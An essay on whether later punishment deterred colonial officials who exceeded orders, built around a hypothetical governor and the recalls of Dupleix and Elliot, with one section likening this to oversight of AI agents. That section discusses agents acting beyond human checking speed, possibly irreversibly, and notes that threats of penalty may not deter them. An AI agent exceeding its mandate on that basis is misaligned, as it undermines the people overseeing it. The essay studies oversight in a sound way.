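# Career punishment as a deterrent: after-the-fact review of distant colonial officials and of AI agents

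## Officials months from home, and review after the act

Until the telegraph spread in the second half of the nineteenth century, European states and trading companies could communicate with their overseas territories only by ship. The home government, meaning the ministers or company directors to whom a colonial official answered, could tell him beforehand what it wanted and judge him afterwards, but it could seldom stop him while he acted. Such an official, the "man on the spot", was far from his government and had to decide before instructions could reach him. He might start a war or annex a kingdom, and London or Paris would hear of it weeks or months later.

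Only after-the-fact review remained, in which an act is judged once it is done and penalties or corrections follow. On one view, even this late review restrained officials, because a man who overstepped could expect censure, recall and a ruined career. But some officials overstepped anyway, and some of them prospered. The disagreement matters today because people now give tasks to AI systems that can act faster than anyone can check them, so they too must often judge after the event.

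### General instructions and slow ships

A governor went out with general instructions and wide discretion over how to apply them. In the East India Company, which ruled much of India until 1858, officials wrote down their orders and reasons, members of a governor's council recorded their opinions separately, and the correspondence went to London for the directors and a government board to examine. The Company's defenders thought this record was a better safeguard of good government than any debate in Parliament. They also argued that a governor-general could nearly always tell from earlier dispatches whether London would approve of his plans. They admitted that war was an exception. In an emergency the governor-general decided, and London could only give an opinion afterwards, which might influence later decisions.

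This kind of review needs readers, and the Crown's other colonies had few. According to Middleton's *Corruption, despotism, and the Colonial Office, c. 1820–1850*, the London department responsible for some forty dependencies employed about 25 permanent officials in the second quarter of the nineteenth century, most of them clerks who copied letters. Critics assumed that few people in Britain knew or cared what happened in the colonies, and few members attended colonial debates in Parliament except in a crisis. Although those critics had their own causes to promote, and the department's reputation recovered in the 1850s, a staff that small could not have reviewed very much closely.

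Sea mail added months of delay. *Across the Oceans* (Laakso 2007), a history of overseas business mail, traces a letter written at Meerut, near Delhi, on 22 April 1806. The Calcutta post office stamped it about five months later, and it reached London on 14 April 1807, almost a year after it was written. That was slow but not extraordinary, since the official average for a letter from Britain to India was 180 days. At that rate, a report home and an order back could take a year, not counting the time London took to decide. The voyage itself was shorter, with contemporaries reporting an average of 117 days from London to Bombay by sea, according to the Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days*. Much of the difference was probably time spent waiting for a ship. Laakso found that 57 Company ships left England for the East in 1812, but they sailed in convoys, so there were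 only ten chances to send mail that year. Only one ship sailed between mid-July and late December. A correspondent in London who wrote to India that year waited somewhat over fourteen months for an answer, and the quickest answers came back on the same ships that had carried the letters out.

Exceptional news could travel much faster. Word of the peace with France in 1814 reached Basra, at the head of the Persian Gulf, in 22 days. But to control an official, a home government had to receive his report and get a reply back to him, so one fast courier was not enough.

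Steamships and railways sped up communication with India well before the long-distance telegraph did. News from Calcutta took 128 days to reach London in 1820 and 35 in 1860, while the time from Bombay fell from 121 days to 25. A direct telegraph line to India opened in 1870.

South Africa got its cable later. In 1878 an urgent message went by steamer to an Atlantic island such as Madeira, and by wire from there. Sir Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in South Africa, dated one telegram 5 November 1878. The Colonial Office received it eighteen days later, on 23 November, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. Asked why no one had telegraphed back, the colonial secretary said that a dispatch of 21 November had practically answered the message, and that a wire to Madeira would have been too late for the mail steamer before the one carrying that dispatch. The sea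 leg alone could take longer than eighteen days. Hansard records a minister telling the Lords in February 1879 that the steamer *Asiatic* had taken between 21 and 22 days to get from Cape Town to Madeira.

Ships made communication slow, but an official had some control over how much the delay mattered. Frere pleaded that a reply from London would have taken two months. According to the Colonial Office minutes recounted in Snapshots of Empire's *Civilizing Empire* (2016), staff answered that he could have raised the matter early enough for ministers to agree or to forbid it. An official who wanted a free hand could get one by writing late. In September 1879, The Spectator expected Cape Town to have instantaneous communication with London by the middle of October, which would end that excuse. The magazine thought the cable would strengthen the authorities in South Africa, but didn't mention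 that it would also give London more control over them.

### What a home government could do to him

The mildest penalty was a private letter of rebuke that stayed in the files. It somewhat lowered the official's standing with the people who decided his next appointment, but did not affect his pay, post or public reputation. Colonial service rules eventually made the reprimand and the severe reprimand separate punishments.

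Censure, a formal statement of blame, hurt far more when it was published. In March 1879 the colonial secretary censured Frere for declaring war without permission and published the dispatches, whose language The Spectator described as "of the most deliberate severity". He also narrowed Frere's discretion by forbidding any annexation that London had not approved first. Yet Frere stayed in office, and the opposition in the Lords moved a resolution, printed in Hansard, regretting that a man under censure was still in charge.

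A government could also take away part of an official's command. The Spectator's *News of the Week* reported that, two months after the censure, ministers gave Natal and the Transvaal to Sir Garnet Wolseley and left Frere the rest of the South African colonies. An official treated this way kept a title but publicly lost the territory the quarrel was about.

The penalties for junior officers were mostly financial. Under the *Regulations for His Majesty's colonial services*, a governor could dismiss an officer whose pensionable pay was no more than £200 a year if he stated the grounds in writing and let the officer answer them. He could instead demote the officer, cut his salary temporarily or permanently, or dock the pay then due.

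The penalty that most threatened a governor was recall, an order that ended his posting and brought him home. Colonial officers held their posts at the pleasure of the Crown, and the secretary of state needed no special formalities to announce that the Crown had ended an appointment. A recalled official lost his salary and authority at once, and very likely his hopes of promotion and honours. When the Crown removed a better-paid officer for general inefficiency, the *Regulations for His Majesty's colonial services* left his pension to be decided under the colony's laws, so he could lose his post but keep his pension.

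Prosecution was the most severe sanction and was rare for men of high rank. A colonial officer convicted of a crime stopped receiving his salary from the day of conviction, while the governor considered his case. For a high official, the trial itself could be the punishment. Warren Hastings, the first governor-general of Bengal, was tried on impeachment before the House of Lords from 1788 to 1795. He was acquitted, but spent most of his fortune on his defence.

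The career stake is the pay, promotion, honours, pension and reputation that an official would lose by dismissal or disgrace. Penalties affected different parts of this stake, and they can be ranked by more than severity. A published censure could ruin an official's reputation but leave him with all the powers he had abused. A friendly recall, accompanied by a decoration, removed him from power without damaging his reputation.

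### Four things late review can do

Deterrence means that people hold back because they expect a penalty, whether they are the ones threatened or are only watching. It has to work before the act, so it depends on what they expect and how much they care.

Incapacitation stops further harm by removing an official's power to act, whether or not the prospect of losing it ever restrained him. Colonial rules included an unusually pure form of it. When regular proceedings would take time and an officer had, for example, public money in his keeping, the governor could provisionally bar him from his duties at once, before anyone had found him guilty.

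Late review can also undo what an official has done. Lord Dalhousie, governor-general of India from 1848 to 1856, annexed several Indian states, but the home authorities disallowed the annexation of Kerouli so promptly that it never took effect. This is possible when the act mainly changed legal status. Review can do little to repair a burned town, and repair gets harder as people arrange their lives around the change.

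Finally, an institution can learn from a review. A dispatch that laid down a principle after one governor's mistake stayed in the correspondence that later governors read, so it could improve their conduct even if London punished nobody. An official who understands a rule may follow it without fearing the consequences of breaking it.

Because one recall can serve all four purposes, observers easily mistake which one it served. In an invented case, Governor Marsh runs a port five months' sail from London, under instructions not to attack the neighbouring ruler. In January he attacks and burns two towns. He is 63, has a private income and wants no further post. The news reaches London in June. Ministers take a month to decide to recall him, and the order arrives in December, eleven months after the attack. By then Marsh has troops and boats ready for a second attack in the new year, which his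 successor cancels.

The recall prevented that second attack purely by incapacitation. Marsh knew all along that London could remove him, but this changed neither what he did in January nor what he was preparing in December. The recall may yet deter his successor, or governors elsewhere who hear of it, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

Suppose instead that Marsh is 40 and wants a larger governorship. He considers the attack in January, but drops the idea because he might be recalled. Deterrence has worked, and London never learns that he considered attacking. This makes it hard to judge deterrence by counting recalls, because the governors who were deterred mostly left no record of it.

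The example also shows how delay weakens incapacitation. An official can go on doing harm while the report travels, the government deliberates, and the order travels back. For Marsh, that came to eleven months. With two months for an exchange, Frere's figure for South Africa in 1878, it would have been two months plus the time the cabinet took to decide. Deterrence depends less directly on the mail, since a late penalty may still frighten an official who is sure it will come.

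### The AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as database queries, web requests, email or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), the user delegates the goal and the agent chooses the actions. For example, an ordinary chatbot might draft a travel itinerary, while an agent can compare prices, work through the booking sites and pay with the user's stored card. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) includes this choice of actions in its definition, under which a language model determines during the task which steps to take, in what order and how many. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Singapore's official framework, which acknowledges that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent", and autonomy is a matter of degree.

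Like a colonial governor, an AI agent receives a goal in general terms from someone else and decides for itself how to reach it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) compares AI agents to agents in law, who act for another party, and adds that the technical definition does not require an AI agent to be a legal person. Review of a governor came late because he was far away. An AI agent may be running in the next room, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people struggle to oversee systems that work at superhuman speed and scale, and that some of an agent's actions may be irreversible.

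Three of the four functions carry over easily to such a system. Its operators can incapacitate it by shutting it off or withdrawing its access, without waiting for a ship to carry the order. They can reverse some of what it did. They can also change the model, the instructions or their own procedures in response to what went wrong. It is doubtful that deterrence carries over. *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs*, a security trade press article from SecureWorld, describes an AI as something that "cannot carry consequences but can be adjusted or removed", and treats removal as protection for everyone else, not as punishment. Giessler (2026) writes that "the agent is exposed to nothing", while the people affected by its acts are fully exposed.

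Both are assertions, and neither settles whether someone could give an agent something to lose or make a person bear the loss instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh, who describe a version of each. An agent could have legal personhood and assets from which a court could satisfy a judgment, or every agent could be tied to a legally responsible human. A governor needed no such arrangement because he already had a salary, a reputation and years of career ahead of him. If late review worked because officials feared for their futures, it is unclear how much it would deter an agent that may have no such future.

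## How the threat of a ruined career could restrain a distant official, and how it could fail

The view that late review restrained officials assumes that an official decided whether to overstep by comparing what he might gain with what he might lose. Economists have analysed similar choices by thieves, policemen and employees. A distant governor's position was comparable, since his employer could not watch him but could take away a job he valued once the truth came out. The same analysis also gives several conditions under which the threat of a ruined career would have little effect, and one under which ambition would push an official towards disobedience.

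### The career as a bond

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects more satisfaction from it than from other uses of his time and money. His expectation depends on how likely punishment is and how severe it would be. If he is indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a one-in-two chance of losing £10,000 deters him as much as a one-in-ten chance of losing £50,000. The rarer, larger loss would deter him more if he disliked risk and less if he enjoyed it.

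In the simplest version of Becker's model, a government can save money by punishing very few offenders very harshly, because catching them is expensive. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries tended to punish this way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The Colonial Office had too few staff to watch many officials, but it could end a man's career at little expense. However, judges commonly hold that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and Becker pointed out that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk. If the governors most inclined to start wars also liked risk, a rare but ruinous penalty would have deterred them least.

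Modern employers do not rely on rare, harsh penalties either. In *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) found that American firms spent heavily on watching their staff. About 7% of private-sector workers outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and firms checked every expense claim instead of checking a few and punishing cheats severely. The researchers thought the most plausible explanations were that the law limits penalties and that harsh punishment damages morale. The law put much less constraint on the Crown, which could dismiss colonial officers at will, but morale may well have mattered.

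A career can work like a bond, a sum that a person forfeits for misconduct. To deter bribe-taking, Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed that an officer pay a bond on appointment and lose it if dismissed for misconduct. An honest officer would get the money back through generous pay and a pension. Few employers ask for cash up front. Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, noted that an airline made the news by charging trainee flight attendants $250 to $1,000 for a training course.

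Edward Lazear argued in 1979 that the timing of pay could serve the same purpose. An employer underpays workers when they are young and overpays them when they are older, so a dismissed worker loses the well-paid years. Tests have had mixed results. Stern and Todd, in *A Test of Lazear's Mandatory Retirement Model*, noted that pension plans and mandatory retirement tend to go together, which fits the theory, but their estimates of how American men retired contradicted one of the theory's important implications. Neither result shows directly whether the fear of losing a pension prevents misconduct. Some scholars still think the approach is promising for armed officials with wide discretion, and Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply similar reasoning to American police.

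Deferred pay is a weak deterrent at the start of a career. Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, compare a worker's deferred wages to a trust fund, which he forfeits if his employer catches him shirking. He works honestly only if the fund, multiplied by the chance of detection, at least equals his gain from shirking. A new recruit has no fund yet, so he has little to lose unless dismissal also carries a heavy stigma. They suggest putting recruits in jobs that are easy to watch and moving them to more responsible ones as their funds grow. By that reasoning, a home government should have sent only long-serving men to its most distant posts.

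But a young official still had a reputation to make. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled managers whose talent nobody yet knows. Employers infer it from results and set later pay accordingly. Early results affect their judgment most because they know least then, so young managers have the strongest reason to work hard. The incentive weakens as employers' opinions settle, and disappears for a manager who expects no later jobs. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, corrected errors in the mathematics without qualitatively changing the results. A colonial service that offered both promotion and a forfeitable pension could therefore have had some hold on an official throughout his career, first through his reputation and later through his pension.

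### A condition for holding back

A single inequality can express this case for late review. An official holds back if

g < p × d^T × S

Here g is his personal gain from overstepping, which may include glory as well as money. p is the chance of punishment, T is the delay in years before the penalty falls, and S is the value he puts on his career stake. The yearly discount factor d measures how much he cares now about a loss a year away. At d = 0.95, losing £100 next year is as bad to him as losing £95 today.

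Take the younger, ambitious version of Governor Marsh. Suppose his stake is £30,000, he expects London to punish an unauthorised attack with probability 0.5, and the penalty would take a year to arrive. The threat is then worth 0.5 × 0.95 × £30,000, or £14,250, and he will hold back unless the attack would bring him at least that much. With the same stake and discount factor, other delays and probabilities give these values:

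| Chance of punishment | Delay | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | £15,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 year | £14,250 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | £13,538 |
| 0.5 | 5 years | £11,607 |
| 0.4 | 1 year | £11,400 |
| 0.25 | 1 year | £7,125 |

Each year of delay weakens the threat by only 5%, so lengthening the delay from one year to five weakens it slightly less than cutting the chance of punishment from 0.5 to 0.4. On these figures, slow ships were a minor problem for deterrence, and a government that wanted obedience had more to gain from punishing reliably than from faster mail.

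Delaying dismissal can make it a harsher punishment. Akerlof and Katz mostly assume that an employer dismisses a shirker at once, but they point out that he would lose more if he were dismissed just before retirement, when he would have no time left to earn money elsewhere. The delay works only if he does not know he has been caught, because otherwise he would look for another job in the meantime. A governor usually knew that a report was on its way, and could use the time to write to his friends in London.

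Delay seriously weakens the threat when p or S shrinks in the meantime. Witnesses die, ministries change, and a new conquest comes to seem like a settled part of the empire. If the penalty took three years instead of one and nothing else changed, the threat to Marsh would still be worth £12,861. If the chance of punishment also fell from 0.5 to 0.3, it would be worth only £7,716. Delay also matters more to an impatient official. If his discount factor is 0.7, the original threat is worth £10,500 after one year and £5,145 after three.

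### When London punishes only failure

Judging by outcome means punishing failure and excusing success, whatever rule the official broke. Suppose Marsh thinks his attack has a 0.3 chance of failing, and that London would punish a failure with probability 0.8 but forgive a victory. His chance of punishment is then 0.24, and the threat falls from £14,250 to £6,840.

A victory might also earn him a title or a better post. If he values that reward at £12,000, has a 0.7 chance of winning it and must wait a year for it, it is worth £7,980 to him now. His career stake is as large as before, but he comes out £1,140 ahead even when g is zero. The chance of advancement therefore gives him a reason to disobey and attack, even without any hope of plunder.

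Faster communication would not change this choice if London used it only to reward and punish. The reward and the penalty both come a year later, so he discounts them equally. Even with no delay, the expected reward of £8,400 would exceed the expected loss of £7,200, and he would still attack. A telegraph could stop him only if London used it to forbid the attack in time, which would be prevention rather than deterrence.

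Judging by outcome does deter some attacks. On these figures Marsh breaks even when the chance of failure is one in three, so he would drop any riskier plan. But an official who expects to win can still ignore his orders, so deterrence depends on how well he judges his chances. If Marsh's attack actually has a 50% chance of failing, the expected penalty is £11,400 and the expected reward only £5,700, which ought to stop him, but it will not if he believes the chance of failure is 30%.

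A home government could end up judging disobedience by its results without meaning to. A successful attack might leave it with territory or revenue it wanted to keep and a popular hero who would be awkward to disgrace, while a failed one left it with debts, dead soldiers and hostile questions in Parliament. Ministers could sincerely promise to punish all disobedience and still be unwilling to do so after a victory. An official who understood this would not have taken the promise seriously.

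Ordinary career incentives can also weaken the deterrent. In Holmstrom's model, a manager cares about results because they are evidence of his talent. An unauthorised victory shows that a governor is disobedient but also that he can win, and whoever makes the next appointment may care more about the victory. Holmstrom concluded that career motives can do good or harm, depending on how closely a person's career interests match his employer's interests. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who relies on ambition to keep officials obedient.

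The threat can also stop deterring an official once he has overstepped. Dickens and colleagues cite an old objection to very harsh penalties: a thief who faces execution for taking $10 might as well take $10,000. Judging officials by outcome makes this problem worse. If Marsh's first attack goes badly, he already faces a 0.8 chance of ruin, which only a victory can remove. A second attack with a 0.2 chance of success would improve his own prospects, however many soldiers died in it.

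### Officials with little to lose or little to fear

An official who had already made his fortune needed his career less. If Marsh were rich enough to value his post and prospects at only £8,000, the threat would fall to £3,800, even if punishment were just as likely as before. An official could also make his fortune by overstepping, and he would keep the money if dismissal were his only punishment.

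Age could weaken the threat or strengthen it. An official close to retirement no longer had a reputation to build for the next post, so the incentive in Holmstrom's model had mostly faded. But his trust fund would be at its largest, provided that dismissal cost him his pension, which colonial regulations did not guarantee. Recall also harmed some officials more than others. Dupleix died poor after France recalled him from India, while Elliot went on to govern other colonies after Britain recalled him from China.

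Powerful patrons could persuade ministers not to punish an official, which lowered p, and if that failed they could find him another post, which lowered S. The difficulty of replacing him also protected him, since London had to find someone competent who was willing to go and then wait months for him to arrive. Removing a governor in the middle of a war could endanger the troops he had sent into it, so an official who started a war might make himself harder to dismiss.

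Vague orders made disobedience hard to prove. If London told Marsh to "protect the trade of the port", he could describe almost any attack as obedience. Vague orders also put obedient officials at risk, because ministers could later decide that a reasonable reading had been wrong. The threat then deters only through the extra risk of punishment that disobedience brings. If Marsh faces a 0.5 chance of punishment when he attacks and a 0.2 chance when he does not, the threat is worth 0.3 × 0.95 × £30,000, or £8,550.

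An unscrupulous employer creates the same problem because, as Dickens and colleagues point out, a firm holding a worker's bond has a reason to accuse him falsely and keep the money. Paying forfeited bonds to charity would not fully solve this, since the firm could still use the threat to extract favours. A minister gained no money by ruining a governor, but he might escape blame for his own policy. An official who expected to be blamed whatever he did had less reason to obey.

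### Officials too frightened to act

A severe threat could also stop an official from using discretion that his government wanted him to use. London gave general instructions because it could not foresee every emergency. Suppose a neighbouring ruler is gathering troops, and a quick expedition would save the government an expected £50,000. Marsh would gain nothing from it himself, and he sees a 0.1 chance that London will later call it disobedience. That risk costs him an expected £2,850, so if he thinks only of his career, he stays where he is. A larger career stake would discourage him more from attacking his neighbours for glory, but also from defending the port.

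Holmstrom found a similar problem among managers who choose investments. A failed project suggests that the manager lacks talent, so a manager who dislikes risk would rather propose nothing and claim that he saw no worthwhile opportunity, which his employer cannot disprove. In a version of the model where the manager cannot show what he knew about a project's prospects, even one who is indifferent to risk ends up never investing. A governor who did nothing likewise left less for a reviewer in London to criticise, unless disaster followed.

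Concern for a career can make officials timid or rash, depending on what their service rewards. Holmstrom notes that managers would be less averse to risk if rewards rose steeply with perceived talent. A service that gave titles to conquerors would have encouraged risk-taking, while one that steadily promoted anyone who avoided trouble would have encouraged inaction.

A reviewer could reduce both dangers by asking whether a decision was reasonable given what the official knew when he made it. The East India Company's written reasons helped, because they recorded what a governor claimed to know before anyone knew the outcome. He might slant his account, but London could check it against his council's.

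### What the threat requires

A later penalty deters only if reviewers can identify the agent who acted. This is easy with a signed order, but when several officials shape a decision, each can blame the others. The agent must also still be around when the penalty arrives. A governor who expected to die or retire first could ignore it almost entirely.

The threat of a ruined career can restrain a distant official only if he values that career, because otherwise losing it would not deter him. He must also foresee the penalty when he makes his choice, because a punishment he learns about only afterwards cannot influence it. And he must be unable to escape the penalty through a patron, a private fortune or a victory that leads his superiors to overlook his disobedience.

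If the threat completely fails in one of these respects, strength in another cannot make up for it. In the inequality, if either p or S is zero, the threat has no deterrent effect, however large the other is.

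## Dupleix and Elliot: two recalls that ended differently

France recalled Joseph François Dupleix from India in 1754, and Britain recalled Captain Charles Elliot from China in 1841. Both men, stationed months from home by ship, had pursued policies their governments did not want. Dupleix never held office again and died still trying to get money from the French East India Company. Elliot learned of his next appointment on the voyage home and later governed three colonies. If the threat of a ruined career restrained such men, there should be some sign that they expected the penalty and acted differently because of it.

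### Dupleix's wars

Dupleix went to India as a servant of the Company, made a fortune by trading on his own account, and became governor-general of the French settlements in 1742. The directors wanted trade and dividends, and in 1743 they told him to cut spending and stop work on the fortifications of Pondicherry, his capital. He went on building, and they later approved. He learned from this small act of disobedience that the directors might forgive him for disobeying orders if the result was useful.

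After Britain and France made peace in 1748, Dupleix lent French troops to Indian princes who were fighting over the succession in the Carnatic and the Deccan, in southern India. The British Company backed their rivals. When Dupleix's candidates won, they rewarded the French with land, revenue and titles. His directors pressed him to make peace, and he assured them that the revenue from his new districts would pay for the fighting. In 1752, while the wars were going well, Louis XV made him a marquis.

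Dupleix began to lose ground in August 1751, when Robert Clive seized Arcot, the capital of the Carnatic, with 210 men. In June 1752 a French force surrendered near Trichinopoly. The war dragged on and used up money. The French government wanted a settlement with Britain, so it sent Charles Godeheu, a director of the French East India Company, to replace Dupleix and to arrest him if necessary. Godeheu took over in August 1754, 26 months after the surrender, and Dupleix sailed for France that October. In December Godeheu signed a treaty under which the French and British companies were to give up political activity in India and keep to trade.

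Since 1749, Dupleix had been fighting wars that the directors disliked, and he had received a title in that time, so disobedience alone doesn't explain his recall. After he received the title, he began to lose, the costs mounted, and his wars got in the way of peace with Britain. It is hard to say which of these mattered most, since defeat made the wars so expensive. But a governor who had conquered the Carnatic cheaply would probably have kept his post, even if he had disobeyed his instructions.

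### How far Dupleix fell

Dupleix had put his own fortune into the wars and expected the Company to repay him. The Company refused to acknowledge the debt, and the government, which thought him greedy and ambitious, would not help. He pursued a claim for several million livres until he died in Paris in November 1763, nine years after leaving India. Shortly before his death he described himself as destitute. He had reason to exaggerate because he was still pressing his claim, but his biographers agree that he died in obscurity with the money unpaid. No court had convicted him of anything, and he was still a marquis. France put up statues of him in 1870, more than a century after his death.

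Dupleix's poverty was only partly a punishment. The recall took away his post and his influence, but he lost the money because he had already spent it on a policy that the Company abandoned and would not pay for. A colleague who studied his case might have concluded that it was unwise to lend the Company money, rather than unwise to disobey it.

There is little sign that Dupleix foresaw any of this while he could still have avoided it. His early disobedience had gone unpunished, and his victories had brought him honours. Later, he had a financial reason to continue, since he could hope to recover his money from the revenues of the Carnatic only if the French side won. Making peace in 1753 would therefore have cost him a great deal even if Paris had left him in office. His fortune had the opposite effect to the bond that economists recommend, because he would forfeit it by obeying.

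Dupleix certainly knew how harshly France could treat a commander. Bertrand-François Mahé de La Bourdonnais captured Madras from the British in 1746 and agreed to return it for a ransom. Dupleix refused to honour the agreement and sent accusations against him to Paris. La Bourdonnais was held in the Bastille from 1748 until a tribunal acquitted him in 1751, and he died two years later. The comte de Lally, who commanded the French in India in the next war, surrendered Pondicherry in 1761. A Paris court convicted him of betraying the king's interests, and he was executed in 1766. Voltaire campaigned to clear his name, and the royal council annulled the judgment in 1778. These penalties were frightening, but they gave other officials little extra reason to obey because they had little to do with obedience. La Bourdonnais was punished despite winning, and Lally was punished for losing a war that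 France was losing almost everywhere.

### Elliot's instructions

Elliot, a naval officer, had been in charge of British trade in China since 1836. He first greatly exceeded his authority in 1839, when the Chinese commissioner Lin Zexu confined the foreign merchants at Canton and demanded their opium. Elliot told the British merchants to hand over more than 20,000 chests and promised, without authority, that their government would compensate them. The government did not punish him. The foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, defended his conduct in a letter to the Chinese government, sent an expedition to recover the money, and made him joint plenipotentiary, an envoy with power to conclude a treaty, alongside his cousin Admiral George Elliot.

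Palmerston had sometimes been an inattentive superior. In March 1840 The Spectator complained that he had left an important despatch from China unanswered from July to November, and had then sent a letter of about twenty lines. But *Captain Elliot and the Founding of Hong Kong* (Bursey, 2018) describes his orders for the expedition as operationally specific, with no room for discretion. The force was to blockade the Pearl River and other ports, occupy the island of Zhoushan (which the British called Chusan), and deliver Palmerston's demands near Beijing. Elliot, however, thought that pressure on Beijing would fail unless the British first controlled Canton, and he wanted to use as little force as possible.

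The expedition took Zhoushan easily in July 1840, but talks near Beijing settled nothing and moved to Canton. The admiral fell ill and went home, leaving Charles Elliot in sole charge. On 7 January 1841 British forces captured the outer forts on the river below Canton. Elliot then stopped the attack, and on 20 January he announced the Convention of Chuenpi, a preliminary agreement with the imperial commissioner, Qishan. It differed from his orders on almost every point that Palmerston cared about:

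| What Palmerston had ordered | What Elliot accepted |
|---|---|
| The full value of the surrendered opium | $6 million, in instalments until 1846 |
| The cost of the expedition | Nothing |
| Zhoushan to be held until China had paid | Zhoushan to be returned at once |
| An island under secure British control | Hong Kong, with Chinese duties still payable on its trade |
| A new opening for trade further north | Nothing |

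Qishan never signed the agreement, but Elliot took possession of Hong Kong on 26 January and ordered the garrison out of Zhoushan, giving up his best leverage before he had a binding treaty.

### Palmerston's rebuke

The news reached Palmerston on 9 April, 79 days after the announcement. The next day he wrote to Queen Victoria, in a letter included in Project Gutenberg's edition of her correspondence, that Elliot "seems to have wholly disregarded the instructions" and had accepted very inadequate terms when the fleet's success allowed him to dictate his own. Palmerston complained that Britain would hold Hong Kong only with China's permission, as Portugal held Macao, though he admitted that "much has been accomplished". The Queen was vexed too, but her husband was amused that she had acquired Hong Kong, and they joked about making their baby daughter its princess.

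Palmerston was blunter with Elliot himself. "You have disobeyed and neglected your Instructions," he wrote in the letter Bursey quotes. He called Hong Kong "a barren Island with hardly a House upon it", but admitted he might be wrong about its prospects for trade.

Both letters accuse Elliot of disobeying and of getting too little. Palmerston may not have separated the two accusations, since most of the orders were to get particular things. But Elliot's earlier treatment suggests that the poor result did more than the disobedience to end his posting. In 1839 he had committed the government to an enormous payment without permission, and it had backed him because his promise gave it a claim against China. In 1841 his disobedience left it with less than it wanted and a bill for the war. Bursey thinks that ministers and the public might have judged him very differently if London had received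 a full report of his later success at Canton before it wrote the recall letter.

The prime minister, Lord Melbourne, also thought the indemnity too small, but he doubted that it was wise to disavow the agreement. He argued in April that it saved British honour, and that a renewed war might lose Britain more than it gained. But the cabinet rejected the agreement on Friday 30 April. It decided to demand more from China, recall Elliot and send out Sir Henry Pottinger, an officer of the East India Company.

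Elliot learned of his recall on 24 July, and Pottinger arrived on 9 August, 201 days after the agreement. Elliot ran British policy in China throughout that time. He captured more forts and reopened the trade at Canton. In late May, when the letter recalling him was already on its way, he stopped General Sir Hugh Gough from storming the city and accepted a ransom of $6 million instead. In June he sold the first plots of land in Hong Kong and declared it a free port.

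The recall removed Elliot from power but reversed only some of what he had done. Pottinger retook Zhoushan within a few months. The settlement at Hong Kong was harder to reverse, because merchants had begun building there within days of the British taking possession. The Foreign Office sent orders to stop developing it, but they either arrived too late or had no effect. Pottinger concluded that the settlement had grown too much for Britain to give Hong Kong back.

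### Did Elliot see it coming?

According to Bursey, the recall surprised Elliot but was not entirely unexpected. He knew that he kept his post only as long as the foreign secretary approved of him, and that he had sometimes gone to the limit of his instructions. He responded by writing everything down. In the nearly four years before the war, he sent London more than three times as many letters as he received, and his were usually much longer. The threat of recall clearly led him to defend his decisions thoroughly, but there is much less evidence that it changed them.

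Concern for his reputation may have hurried Elliot into the agreement that cost him his post. He had come back from the north without what Palmerston had sent him to get, and he knew that other Britons in China thought him indecisive. Bursey believes this made him keen to show a positive result. An official in that position can be tempted to accept a poor agreement now, because a better one may come too late to save his reputation. Nobody can tell how much this influenced Elliot, who also sincerely disliked killing people who could not defend themselves.

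That conviction is the main reason his case fits badly with the simple picture of an official weighing his gain against his loss. Elliot doesn't seem to have wanted plunder or glory from the Convention. He thought Britain would gain more from the goodwill of the people of Canton than from burning their city, and that his superiors did not understand China. On the way home he told his sister that the government could neither give him nor take away the distinction he had earned. A man who has just lost his post would naturally say so, but it fits his earlier behaviour. A threat to an official's career deters him less when he is sure he is right and expects events to prove it.

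### How ruined was he?

Elliot lost his office in the recall, and in early 1842 he was in London, temporarily without pay, while the Treasury questioned him about expenses at Hong Kong. The *Morning Post* mocked his titles and called him incompetent, and most of the China merchants were hostile. Sir James Stephen, the senior permanent official at the Colonial Office, sympathised with him but doubted that he would ever escape the slander against him.

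Stephen was too pessimistic. Britain had decided to send Elliot to the Republic of Texas as consul general, on £1,200 a year. Later correspondence shows that Palmerston had promised him diplomatic duties there in a despatch dated 4 August 1841, three months after dismissing him for disobedience and before Elliot had left China. When a member of Parliament questioned the appointment, the new prime minister, Sir Robert Peel, said he had every confidence in Elliot's integrity and ability. Peel's foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, even wrote to Elliot of his "success in China".

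Elliot was ill and lonely in Texas, but better postings followed. He governed Bermuda from 1846 to 1854, Trinidad from 1854 to 1856 and St Helena from 1863 to 1870. The Crown knighted him in 1856, and he became a rear-admiral in 1855 and a full admiral in 1865. The naval ranks are weak evidence of favour, because he held them on the retired list, where officers rose mainly by seniority. The governorships and the knighthood are much stronger evidence, because ministers of several governments had to choose him, and they trusted him with the same kind of discretion he had supposedly abused.

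Elliot's long record and his connections probably helped him survive one minister's anger. His useful friends were at the Colonial Office, where Stephen and Henry Taylor both admired him. Earl Grey, the colonial secretary when Elliot went to Bermuda, had written to the Treasury in 1833 to commend his work in British Guiana. Elliot was also a cousin of both the governor-general of India, Lord Auckland, and the First Lord of the Admiralty, Lord Minto. But Auckland thought Elliot had wasted the expedition and told Minto so, and Auckland's sister Emily Eden ridiculed him in letters to her well-placed friends.

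After his recall, Elliot never again had charge of a war or of negotiations as important as those with China, and Hong Kong has hardly any public memorial to him, although its street names commemorate even junior officials. But his career was far from ruined, so his recall is not an example of a ruinous penalty.

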